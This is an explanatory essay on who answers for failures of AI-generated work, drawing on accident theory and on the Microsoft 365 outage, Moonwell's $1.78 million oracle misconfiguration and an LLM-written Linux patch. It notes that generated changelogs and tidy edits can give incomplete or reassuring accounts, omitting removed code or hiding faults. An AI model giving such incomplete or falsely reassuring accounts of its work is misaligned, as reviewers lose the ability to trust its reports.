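# Who is responsible when AI-generated work fails far from where it was made

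## How responsibility spreads out before a failure

Responsibility for AI-generated work means having to answer for harm the work does after it has passed through other people's hands. The work may be code, a configuration, a file of instructions or the outline of a legal brief. Each of these is an artifact, meaning something one person can pass on and another can use without knowing much about how it was made. A handoff occurs when an artifact moves from one person, team or organisation to the next.

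Since about 1980, philosophers have asked how anyone can be responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Safety researchers who studied reactor accidents and shipwrecks met a similar problem when they found that the person nearest the disaster had usually inherited problems others had created. Both groups developed ideas that apply to generated code with little change.

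### One change, from request to failure

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants refunds to go through even when the bank's server is slow to answer. She asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps, to make the refund service retry when the bank doesn't answer. She knows why she wants this and which bank the shop uses, but her two-sentence request doesn't mention the bank.

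The agent opens some of the shop's files, then writes the code and tests for it. The new code sends the same refund request up to three times. That is safe as long as the bank recognises a repeated request and pays only once, which the shop's bank does. Nobody has written this condition down. The team might be able to find it in a log of the agent's session, if they kept one.

The developer sees the tests pass and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. She knows what she asked for but not what the result depends on. Her colleague reviews the change. He sees the altered lines, a tidy description and the passing tests, but he cannot tell which lines she thought about and which she skimmed. Unless she mentions it, he may not know that an AI wrote them. He approves the change, someone merges it into the shared code, and from then on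 the project's history shows two names and a date.

After release, the code passes to operations staff, who know its version number and that it passed its checks. Months later, another team builds a tool for bulk refunds to customers abroad, through a different bank. That team knows that a refund function exists and that it retries automatically. The foreign bank does not recognise repeated requests, so on the first afternoon that its system responds slowly, the retries refund several hundred customers two or three times. An engineer who has never met the developer or the reviewer has to work out why.

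The developer can truthfully say that her code was right for her bank, the reviewer that the code did what the description promised, and the second team that it used a released function as intended.

### Active failures and latent conditions

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) defined active failures as errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect, usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage "may lie dormant for a long time" until a local trigger brings it out. They come mostly from people far from the accident in time and space, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff. Reason compared them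 to pathogens that live in a body for years before stress or a poison triggers disease.

A decade later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) used a different term, latent conditions, and noted that the decisions behind them may be mistaken "but they need not be". People who look for the original mistake behind a failure may therefore find that nobody made one. The refund code, for example, contained no error when the reviewer approved it, and became dangerous when somebody else's bank became involved.

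Reason's early evidence came from nuclear power. An industry institute analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. People had created at least 92% of them, counting design and manufacturing faults, yet operators had initiated only about 8%. Reason did not show how he reached the 8%, but it matches one subcategory, failure to follow procedures. That subcategory made up 16% of the human performance problems, which were 52% of all causes. If he used that subcategory, he attributed a slightly larger one, "lack of knowledge or training", to the organisation. That is reasonable, but the operator who did not know what to do was still at the controls, so the low figure depends partly on a prior judgment about who is responsible for an operator's lack of knowledge.

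James Reason's well-known model of accidents dates from 1990. He drew the parts of an organisation as planes standing one behind another, from senior decision makers through line management to the final defences, with an accident as a path passing through all of them. By 2000 he was describing the planes as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and harm follows only when holes in many slices briefly line up. For software, the slices would be the tests, the review, a gradual release and the monitoring afterwards.

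The practical advice was to find and fix latent conditions, since nobody can foresee every trigger. Reason thought people would report the weaknesses they saw only in a just culture, one that protects people who make honest mistakes but still holds people accountable for recklessness. He also admitted in 1990 that his metaphor would fail if latent failures were recognisable only in hindsight. This is a concern for software because almost any line of code is a latent condition for some use that nobody has thought of yet.

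### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A large, well-documented latent condition became apparent on 12 November 2026, when many Microsoft 365 customers lost their email and much else. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the company's findings, reports that the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) attributes the disruption to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect existed only in the configuration that Exchange Online used. Three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft wrote that this combination was within normal operating limits and would not have disrupted anything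 without the defect.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's preliminary report, which traces the fault to an update Microsoft shipped for these servers in July. The update passed load testing and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. The fault was lock contention, in which parts of a program queue for the same resource until the queueing itself uses up the processor and memory. This kind of contention gets worse on machines with more processor cores, so the more powerful machines failed first. The load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, perhaps because those would normally be expected to fail first.

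One of Microsoft's defences then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the next healthy server, which had the same defect and went down too. Within two hours, at the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Another defence, the usual tools for undoing a bad change, did not help because the change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour.

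The two reports differ only on why the gateway had reduced capacity, which was one of the contributing causes. The preliminary report said an unrelated issue from the day before had taken out nearly 14% of the capacity. Five days later, the final report attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. This change is a reason to be patient with first accounts of who did what.

*When nobody checks the work* (Roda, 2026) reports that Microsoft called the outage a technical issue unrelated to AI agents or a cyberattack. That denial leaves open whether AI helped write the July update. The case is relevant because it shows how long a defect can go undetected after a test is passed.

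### Are the layers really separate?

The Swiss cheese model spread very widely. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper from 2005, quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum on a conference at which six speakers in a row showed it. Critics have repeatedly objected that the model places the slices in a fixed row, as if each barrier worked and failed independently. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) accordingly groups it with the domino model of the 1930s, as a model in which one event leads to the next.

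Suppose tests, review and gradual release each miss one defect in ten. One defect in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same defects. Generated code pushes the rate towards one in ten, because the agent that misread a request may also write the tests and the description that the reviewer relies on. One misunderstanding then weakens every check in the same way. Microsoft's spare servers had the same problem, because they protected only against faults that the servers did not share.

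Reason's own text is more careful than the drawing. He described how one poor decision at the top leads to thin staffing, bad procedures and weak training lower down, all at once, so these weaknesses have a common cause. In the 2005 paper, the holes open and close "at random", but Reason had written in 2000 that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises a deeper objection, that an accident may not need a hole. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) retells the story of a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day a gearbox ran low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls alone just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when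 the cooling water was only starting to flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every part had done what its specification required.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a manager, an operator or a program, has to keep the system within certain limits. It acts on a picture of the system's current state and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. Accidents happen when the picture no longer matches the system, or when nobody has the job of enforcing a limit. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies three management terms to this control loop: responsibility belongs to the controller, authority is the set of actions the controller may take, and accountability works at least partly through the feedback.

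She applied the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that the catalyst in the reactor could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it. Scientists had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. The operators had written their own instructions for restarting the reactor, although they lacked the experience to do so, and no safety engineer had reviewed the instructions. When the pressure rose, an automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas.

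The catalyst case follows the same pattern as the refund function. A statement about an artifact stopped being true when conditions changed, and people downstream had received the statement without the conditions. In Leveson's terms, the limit that mattered at the shop was that a bank must pay each refund once. Nobody was assigned to enforce it, and the first team got no feedback that its function had a new user. Her approach explains more here than looking for the slice with the hole, because it leads us to ask who should have noticed the change.

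Leveson's method has limits too. She writes that very few scientific comparisons with older methods exist. Her diagrams also depend on a hierarchy, with management above the operators and a regulator above management, which suits a chemical plant. But when strangers in different companies copy an artifact from one another, the analysis may find no one at the top with authority over the whole path.

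### Four questions in one

The question "Who is responsible?" combines at least four questions. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) separates several of them with a hypothetical case in which an AI model writes a division by zero into a university's software, a developer approves it after a careless reading, and a student cannot enrol. We can ask who produced the faulty expression, who should have caught it and who must get the service running again, and each question may have a different answer. Whether anyone deserves blame is a fourth question.

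A failure can have many correct explanations. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. In her 2004 paper Leveson listed seven explanations of that keystroke, including pilot error, the design of the computer, the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains what happened. She observed that investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop tracing causes once they reach a suitable person.

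A duty to check comes from a role, a contract or a law, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The careless developer had this duty even though the model, which had no duties, wrote the expression. Blame also depends on what a person knew, what they could have done about it, and whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Ignoring these factors produces what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

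People who deserve no blame can still have to pay for a failure or repair it. A shop may owe its customers a correct bill whoever wrote the billing code, and the engineer on call has to fix faults she did not cause. Camargo points out that tracing a defect back through the model to its training data does not make everyone in that history responsible. Holding someone responsible also requires a duty that applied to them and evidence connecting their contribution to the defect.

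The four questions are easy to miss in Microsoft's outage because Microsoft wrote the update, tested it, ran the servers and repaired them. Once an artifact passes to another organisation, the questions no longer all have the same answer.

### Many hands and missing hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the convenient answers of holding the person at the top responsible for everything or holding the organisation responsible as a whole. He thought one could still judge individuals by what each had contributed and by the excuses each could fairly offer.

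Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Software comes from teams, runs on other companies' machines and contains parts that nobody on the team wrote. She identified four barriers to accountability, none of which depends on AI: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

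Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave no one who meets the usual conditions for responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they could have predicted and controlled it. If a machine's behaviour comes from its own learning, its maker may be unable in principle to do either. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which too many people are candidates for responsibility.

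Matthias's argument applies less to generated artifacts than to an agent that is still running. Nobody can predict exactly what code a model will write, but the code doesn't change once it is written, and anyone can read it, test it or decline to use it. As Camargo points out, an unpredictable generator can produce a perfectly repeatable defect. When such a defect gets through, it will usually be because nobody looked in the right place, which is a more ordinary failing than the one Matthias described.

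In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the general worry into four gaps. The first three are gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their own part, and in officials' ability to explain theirs to the public. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where people do not know or do not take up their duty to prevent harm. An organisation can do much to close this last gap in advance by naming who must check what, and by giving that person time to do it and the power to refuse the work. A gap in blame may remain, and probably should if everyone behaved sensibly, but customers who are owed refunds still need to receive them.

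### What AI generation changes

The most obvious change is the amount of code to review. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a team of eight whose members each produce three times as much code but read no faster. If careful review used to take a fifth of their week, it would now take three fifths. More often, Woodruff thinks, review becomes a rubber stamp without anyone deciding that it should. His post is an opinion piece with second-hand statistics, but this argument doesn't depend on them, because it only multiplies the time spent on review by the increase in code.

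AI can also increase the number of changes people have to review without writing those changes. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported on companies rushing to patch security flaws that AI tools had found. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to do this work alongside 3,000 of its own staff. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to outages at several banks and at the National Security Agency. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". People approving these patches are in the same position as the reviewer in the refund story, but many times a day.

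A subtler change is that reviewers lose a cue about where to look. Hurried human programmers tend to leave signs, such as a clumsy name or a comment expressing doubt, and experienced reviewers slow down when they see them. Generated code and its description can read just as smoothly when the model had no basis for what it wrote.

Without a log of the original session, an AI model also cannot explain later why it wrote a piece of code. If the model is still available, a team can ask it, but the answer will be a new guess at why someone might have written such code. Teams can keep a provenance record, a durable note of who or what produced an artifact and what was done to it afterwards, but they have to start before they know which artifacts will matter.

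Human work has always had these problems too. Woodruff infers from Microsoft's denial about AI agents that the update was properly reviewed human code, yet its defect stayed hidden for a full quarter. He also gives an example from his own work. Years ago, at a company that analysed school data, he designed a reporting system with eleven components when far fewer would have done. It went down in the week when schools count their enrolments. He had left by then, but his former colleagues could still have phoned him.

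## Moonwell: a wrong price that passed every check

At Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lender, a faulty configuration began costing customers money almost as soon as it took effect on 15 February 2026. It was therefore a latent condition only briefly, unlike Microsoft's defect, which ran for more than three months before it did any harm. An AI model, an automated reviewer, human reviewers and a public vote had all let the configuration through before it took effect.

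### Loans, prices and liquidations

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that takes deposits and makes loans without a bank. Depositors earn interest on the tokens they supply. Borrowers must first pledge other tokens worth more than the loan as collateral, because the protocol has no other way to make them repay. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* put the value held in Moonwell at around $90 million in February 2026, down from a peak of $380 million the previous August. Owners of its WELL token vote on changes to the programs and together form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

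The programs value collateral using a price feed, or oracle, which copies outside prices onto the blockchain. When the feed shows that a borrower's collateral no longer safely covers the loan, the rules let anyone liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a small bonus. Bots do most of this. Liquidation normally protects depositors because liquidators repay debt while there is still enough collateral to compensate them. If the collateral runs out first, the unpaid remainder is bad debt, and some depositors cannot get their money back.

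### The missing multiplication

The token at the centre of the incident was cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues to represent ether (ETH) that is earning rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ETH. A dollar price takes one multiplication:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,964 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

Moonwell's new configuration left out the second number. According to the company's post-mortem, which Protos quotes, the feed used "only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate", so it reported a price of about $1.12. The figure was correct in ETH, but the programs treated it as dollars.

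Moonwell changed the price of cbETH unintentionally. The fullest account, Rekt's *Moonwell*, from a site that publishes anonymous writers, describes a routine upgrade called MIP-X43. It put a new wrapper around the price feeds that Chainlink supplies to Moonwell. When a new price makes a loan eligible for liquidation, somebody profits, and the wrapper lets the protocol keep part of that profit, known as oracle extractable value. The upgrade took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC, and bots started liquidating loans in the same block of transactions.

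For example, a borrower might have pledged 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed $11,000. The faulty feed valued that collateral at $11.20, so a bot could repay about $11 of the debt and take all ten tokens. The borrower would have lost the $22,000 of collateral but kept the $11,000 they had borrowed, with $10,989 still unpaid. With no collateral left to recover, they would have had no reason to repay, and the unpaid debt would have become the protocol's loss. Across Moonwell, liquidators took 1,096 cbETH this way. The feed valued it at about $1,230, when its market value was about $2.4 million.

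Other users did the opposite and borrowed cbETH while it was underpriced. If someone could borrow $80 against $100 of collateral, $100 was enough to borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000. Rekt calls this a smaller group, but it may have done more damage to the protocol. Of the $1.78 million in bad debt, $1.03 million was owed in cbETH, and this group probably owed most of it, since few people would pledge cbETH to borrow cbETH.

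Anthias Labs, Moonwell's outside risk manager, noticed the wrong price after four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to 0.01. That stopped new loans at the false price but could not stop bots from liquidating existing ones. Correcting the feed required a vote and a timelock (a mandatory wait before a change takes effect), which together took five days. Moonwell's post-mortem says nobody could bypass them.

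A timelock delays changes so that an insider or attacker cannot push through a harmful one overnight. Here it kept a harmful change in place, much as Microsoft's automatic rerouting spread a failure from server to server. MIP-X43 had presumably gone through the same wait before it took effect. If so, anyone had several days to run the upgrade on a copy of the blockchain and check the resulting prices.

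### What each party could have seen

The core contributor who submitted the change, as pull request 578, was the person best placed to notice the fault. Whoever picks a feed for cbETH needs to know whether it gives prices in ETH or in dollars, and printing the new prices once would have shown $1.12. Protos reports that critics pointed to the contributor's public profile, which showed more than 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, in the past week, about one every ten minutes, day and night. Commit counts are a poor measure of work, since a commit may change only a comma, but no one could have examined that many with much care.

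The commit message credited Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, as co-author. According to Rekt, Claude fixed how the code validated numbers, added a step to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, removed an unused line, and added a test that the reported price was greater than zero. That test was meant to catch negative prices, so a price of $1.12 passes it.

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that can review changes automatically, checked all four changed files and left four comments, but none identified the fault. Both AI tools had access to the configuration, and a feed's name often shows which currency it uses. But a change like this normally contains the names and addresses of feeds, not the prices they report, so a reviewer has to run the code to see the wrong price.

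The human reviewers had the same difficulty. Anyone who works at a crypto lender would find a price of $1.12 for cbETH absurd, but only if they saw the figure. The reviewers saw a tidy change that had passed its tests and already had another reviewer's comments.

Then the token holders voted, and 99.1% approved. They do not approve everything. DefiLlama's *Moonwell Governance*, a list of past votes, shows that 62% voted against a change to the protocol's liquidation incentive in July 2025. A voter can judge a policy question like that from a summary, but a vote is a poor way to check whether a configuration names the right feed.

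Professional audits have similar limits. *Contracts V2 Updates*, an earlier audit for Moonwell by the security firm Halborn, covered named files and pull requests and excluded "financial-related attacks" and later changes. It examined a file called ChainlinkCompositeOracle. A composite oracle combines several feeds, which is necessary to price cbETH in dollars. An auditor can approve such a program, but a later configuration may still fail to use it properly.

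Anthias was the first party known to have compared the reported price with the market price, and it found the fault in four minutes. Making the same comparison before the release would have taken almost no effort.

### Did the AI write the faulty configuration?

The published accounts do not establish whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty line. Moonwell's post-mortem, as Protos quotes it, explains the missing multiplication but not who wrote the line. Protos says the error arrived in pull request 578, which Claude co-authored, so either could have written it. Rekt contradicts itself. Its list of Claude's edits does not include the choice of feed, and it describes the fault as something Claude "did not flag", but near the end it states that "the AI made the error".

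Other accounts differ in how confidently they link Claude to the faulty code. DailyCoin's *$1.8M Gone in Minutes* treats the role of Claude-assisted code as speculation. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, says flatly that Claude "co-authored faulty code". The summary that makes this claim is labeled AI-generated.

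If Rekt's list is complete, Claude edited other lines and missed the fault. But the list cannot prove that a person chose the feed. A co-author credit covers a whole commit and does not show which lines the model wrote. A project's history shows whose account saved a line, but that person may have typed it, copied it from an older file or accepted it from an AI tool without recording that. Moonwell's developers did have AI tools for this kind of work. An undated GitHub record shows that someone added a 321-line instruction file for an AI agent to use "when writing or reviewing solidity code", Solidity being the language of most such programs. Probably only a log of the session in which the feed was chosen would settle the question.

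The lesson depends on whether Claude or the contributor chose the feed. If Claude did, an AI model made a unit error in a financial system, and other teams have a reason to test generated configurations separately. If the contributor did, the case shows only that an AI assistant can work on a change without noticing a serious fault, and the people involved missed it too. Either way, anyone who uses the OECD database to measure how often faulty AI-generated code causes losses will count Moonwell as a case.

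The contributor had a duty to check the change, whether they made the mistake or failed to notice someone else's. Blame is harder to judge without knowing which happened.

### Why more checks did not help

If each of four checks misses 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same error is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or about 0.8%. At Moonwell, however, none of the checks before release compared the price with the market. For this kind of error each check therefore missed 100%, and four of them together missed 100% as well.

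In practice, errors are mixed. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty changes, of which 900 contain ordinary errors that each check misses 30% of the time, and 100 contain an error that none of the checks looks for. About 7 of the 900 get past all four checks, as do all of the 100, for a total of 107. A fifth check of the same kind lowers the total to 102. If the team instead adds a comparison with market prices that catches 90 of the 100 and none of the ordinary errors, the total falls to 17.

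A team could easily overlook this problem even if it measured its checks carefully. Tested alone, each of the four would miss 370 of the 1,000 changes, or 37%. Anyone who multiplied those rates together would expect about 19 faulty changes to get through, less than a fifth of the real number. To find the gap, the team has to compare which errors each check misses.

Even for ordinary errors, the assumption that the checks are independent is optimistic. People often put less effort into a check when they know that others are checking too. Moonwell's reviewers could see that Copilot had already commented, and the voters could assume that engineers had reviewed the proposal.

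### The auditor's accusation and the missing test

A security auditor known as Pashov drew public attention to the line crediting Claude. He first blamed the model, but added that a human decides what to accept and reviews the code. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he later softened his criticism, noting that even senior developers could have made this mistake. He still criticised the project for testing too little.

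Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin thought AI had contributed in a different way, saying that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good". Claude's edits at Moonwell fit that description, because four small, careful repairs make a change look well maintained. They may have reassured a reviewer about the parts Claude had not touched. But no reviewer has said so publicly, and people approved badly chosen price feeds long before AI could tidy the code around them.

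In response to the accusation against Claude, Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that an automated test would catch such an error whether a person or an AI had made it. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was sensible. Ohtamaa also pointed out that Claude could have written such a test.

He was right about this fault. The upgrade was not supposed to change any price, so a test could have compared every price before and after it and stopped the release if any had moved by more than, say, 5%. The price of cbETH fell by 99.95%. Such a test works without anyone specifying what cbETH should cost, regardless of who or what wrote the configuration.

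Ohtamaa also gave the pull request to Claude and asked it which oracle address was incorrect and why this made the ETH rate wrong. The result is weak evidence of whether Claude would have caught the fault in February, because Ohtamaa had already told it that there was a fault and roughly where to look. A fair test would mix the faulty change in with sound ones and ask for an ordinary review.

A test before release would not have prevented all of Moonwell's losses. In November 2025, a feed that had been working began to price one token, wrsETH, at 1,649,934 ETH after an attack on another platform disrupted the market where the token traded. Catching that error would have required a limit on prices in the live system, which Ohtamaa noted was also missing. But a limit that blocks every sudden fall will also block liquidations in a real crash, when depositors need them most.

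Even comparing a price with the market can fail to catch a problem. In August 2026 an attacker bought large amounts of MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and borrowed other tokens against it at the inflated price. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the attacker spent about $7 million raising the price and ended up with 8.7 million DAI, a token worth about a dollar. The feed presumably agreed with the market, because the attacker had changed the market price itself. To prevent this loss, someone would have had to ask whether a token with so few buyers should count as collateral at all.

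Moonwell had reason to examine its price feeds closely before February. A market crash in October 2025 had left it with $1.7 million of bad debt, and the wrsETH failure added $3.7 million less than a month later. According to the proposal to cover the October losses, which appears on the voting site Goverland, contributors were evaluating better oracle configurations for "volatile and long-tail assets". cbETH closely follows the price of ETH, so it probably did not seem to be one of those assets.

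### Who paid

Borrowers who had pledged cbETH and done nothing wrong were the first to lose money. Within days, Moonwell published a recovery plan that listed about 181 borrowers with net losses of $2.68 million. Moonwell calculated the losses by valuing the seized cbETH at $2,200 a token and subtracting the debt that liquidators had repaid (The Cryptonomist, 2026). In the plan, Moonwell stated that users had suffered through no fault of their own and presented repayment as a matter of accountability.

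The plan's figures do not quite match the first reports. The 1,096 cbETH in those reports is worth only $2.41 million at that price, before any deductions. The plan may have included later liquidations, since it covered the period up to 18 February. Its method also ignores the loans. The borrower with 10 cbETH would have a claim of $21,989 while still holding the $11,000 loan, so the figure is fair only if Moonwell still expects borrowers to repay the rest of what they owe.

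The plan offered about $310,000 at once, or less than 12 cents for each dollar lost. The money would come from the treasury of Apollo, a separate DAO that had governed Moonwell's closed branch on another network. According to MEXC's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026), Apollo's token holders had to approve the arrangement first, then Moonwell's. The remaining $2.37 million would come from Moonwell's revenue over up to twelve months, including the extractable value that MIP-X43 had been designed to collect.

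That schedule was optimistic. In August, The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* reported that the new loss was more than four times Moonwell's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of less than $2.2 million a year. At that rate, even a full year's revenue would not have covered the promised payments.

The plan would spread the cost among token holders, who would give up treasury money and future income whether or not they had voted for MIP-X43. It required nothing from the contributor or the reviewers individually. The liquidators would keep their gains, and Rekt notes that they had acted within the protocol's rules.

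Some depositors who had supplied cbETH for others to borrow could not withdraw it, even though no one had liquidated them, because their tokens had gone to people who borrowed at the false price. The Defiant reported in late August, six months after the incident, that compensation for cbETH suppliers was still unresolved. Under a counter-proposal of 22 August, the Moonwell foundation would pay from its own treasury.

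Five days after that proposal, the MAMO attack left a new group of depositors unpaid. They had supplied cbBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026), an AI-written news item based on posts in Moonwell's forum, reports that the depositors were still asking for a repayment plan on 3 November. In September, Anthias had estimated that cash and sound loans covered only about 22% of their deposits. The depositors also asked for a warning in the app, because wallet dashboards still showed the deposits at full value.

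## The Linux kernel patch whose reviewer did not know an AI wrote it

Moonwell's developers credited Claude on a change whose faulty line it may not have written. In 2025, by contrast, an AI model wrote an entire change to the Linux kernel, but only people were credited in the project's history. The change did no known harm, but the maintainer who accepted it later explained publicly what he had overlooked and why.

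### Nineteen lines of tracing code

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Developers propose changes by emailing patches, the equivalent of pull requests, to public mailing lists. Each area of the kernel has a maintainer who decides what to accept. Everyone who passes a patch along adds a Signed-off-by line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute it.

In March 2025 Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer, sent a patch to Steven Rostedt, who maintains the kernel's tracing code. This code records what a running kernel is doing and keeps a table of the types of event it can print. The patch replaced the custom code that managed this table with hashtable.h, a general-purpose library that Levin had written. On the mailing list, Rostedt (2025) called the patch "mostly a clean up" and asked Levin to adapt it to some other recent changes. The final version,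 *[PATCH] tracing* (Levin), added seven lines and removed twelve. Rostedt accepted it, and it became part of Linux 6.15.

That June, Levin told a conference audience that a large language model (LLM) had written the whole patch, including the changelog (the description that stays in the project's history). He had reviewed and tested it. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Levin presented the patch as an example of the small, well-defined tasks that models do well. The old code gave the table's size as 128 entries, but the library needs the size as an exponent of two. The model correctly converted 128 to 7 and removed a calculation that the library made unnecessary.

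On the day Corbet's article appeared, a reader noticed that one line had lost its last word. The old line was

`static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;`

and the new one was

`static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);`

The changelog explained the new library and the new name for the size, but did not mention `__read_mostly`.

### What the missing word does

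A processor copies memory into its cache in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. When one core writes to any part of a block, the other cores have to discard their copies and fetch the block again, even if they only need a neighbouring variable that has not changed. Marking a variable `__read_mostly` places it in memory near others that the kernel often reads but seldom changes, away from those it keeps rewriting.

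The event table fits that description, because the kernel fills it at startup or when someone loads or unloads a module, and otherwise only reads it. But the marking makes little difference to a table of this size. On a 64-bit machine, 128 entries of 8 bytes take up 1,024 bytes, or 16 blocks, and only the first and last can contain other variables. A commenter called comex made this point under Corbet's article and added that newer kernel guidance recommends using the marking sparingly, so dropping it might even have been an improvement. However, nobody had decided to drop it. The library offers a version of the same command that keeps the marking, and the model had not used it.

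Rostedt thought that the marking could probably be removed, since printing trace output is not performance critical, but that this should have been a separate patch. No slowdown or failure has come to light since. A copy of the file, *trace_output.c* (Rostedt, 2008), stored in January 2026 still lacks the marking, so apparently nobody had thought it worth restoring.

### Why the maintainer missed it

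In *ReviewGPT*, a comment posted as nevets (2025), Rostedt explained that he had missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch and would not have "lightly removed" the marking without mentioning it. In another comment, he wrote that he would have looked more closely, and caught the mistake, if he had known that an LLM had generated everything.

Maintainers cannot read every line with equal care. Willy Tarreau, who used to maintain an old version of the kernel, recalled in the same comments that he once had to go through about 6,000 patches in a weekend, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each, even without sleep. He said he caught himself answering yes or no mechanically because a patch resembled an earlier one. A reviewer under such pressure has to decide where to look, and the author's name is one of the quickest guides. A maintainer may check every line of a stranger's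 patch, but when the patch comes from a trusted colleague, they can read the description, confirm that the code matches it, and assume that the colleague would have mentioned anything else.

That assumption depends on who wrote the description. Suppose one conversion in twenty removes a marking like this, and that Levin would mention the removal 95% of the time but a model only half the time. If the description doesn't mention a removal, the chance that there was one is about 1 in 380 if Levin wrote it and 1 in 39 if the model did. A busy maintainer could reasonably skip the check in the first case and do it in the second. Rostedt used the odds for Levin when he should have used those for the model.

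His account is still one person's memory of a small decision, written after others had found the mistake. He also wrote that the patch "definitely looked like it was created by some kind of script" and that he had considered asking Levin about it. So he had some suspicion, but his trust in Levin seems to have outweighed it.

Levin knew that an AI had written the patch and still missed the removal, so knowing this is evidently not enough to make an expert find an AI's mistakes. He said he had felt comfortable sending the patch because he knew hashtable.h. That knowledge would have helped him check that the new code used the library correctly, but it would have helped less with noticing what had been removed from the old line.

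Levin had made the same mistake himself in August 2012, long before models could write kernel code. *[PATCH 16/16] tracing output* (Levin, 2012) proposed almost the same conversion and also dropped `__read_mostly` without mentioning it. A version from that October, *[PATCH v7 16/16] tracing output* (Levin, 2012), which he copied to Rostedt, did the same. The model's 2025 patch used the same new name for the table's size, EVENT_HASH_BITS. The model may have learned from the old patch, which had been in public archives for years, but nobody has shown that it did.

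Rostedt's trust was therefore somewhat misplaced even for patches that Levin wrote himself. This casts doubt on the idea that a human author would have avoided the mistake, though it does not contradict Rostedt's explanation of why he failed to look.

### The argument over disclosure

Many of Corbet's readers cared less about the marking than about Levin's failure to mention the model. A commenter called drago01 saw no need to disclose it, arguing that nobody discloses which editor they used and that what matters is whether the patch is correct, which review is meant to check. Another commenter, SLi, added that the submitter takes responsibility for a bad patch whatever tool produced it.

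Levin pointed out that kernel developers had been submitting tool-generated patches for over a decade. One such tool, Coccinelle, applies the same edit wherever a pattern occurs in the code. Rostedt replied that people who use Coccinelle normally say so, and that he includes his script so others can check whether he got it right. With the script, a reviewer can check one rule instead of a hundred edits. A prompt is less useful to a reviewer because the same prompt can produce different code the next time.

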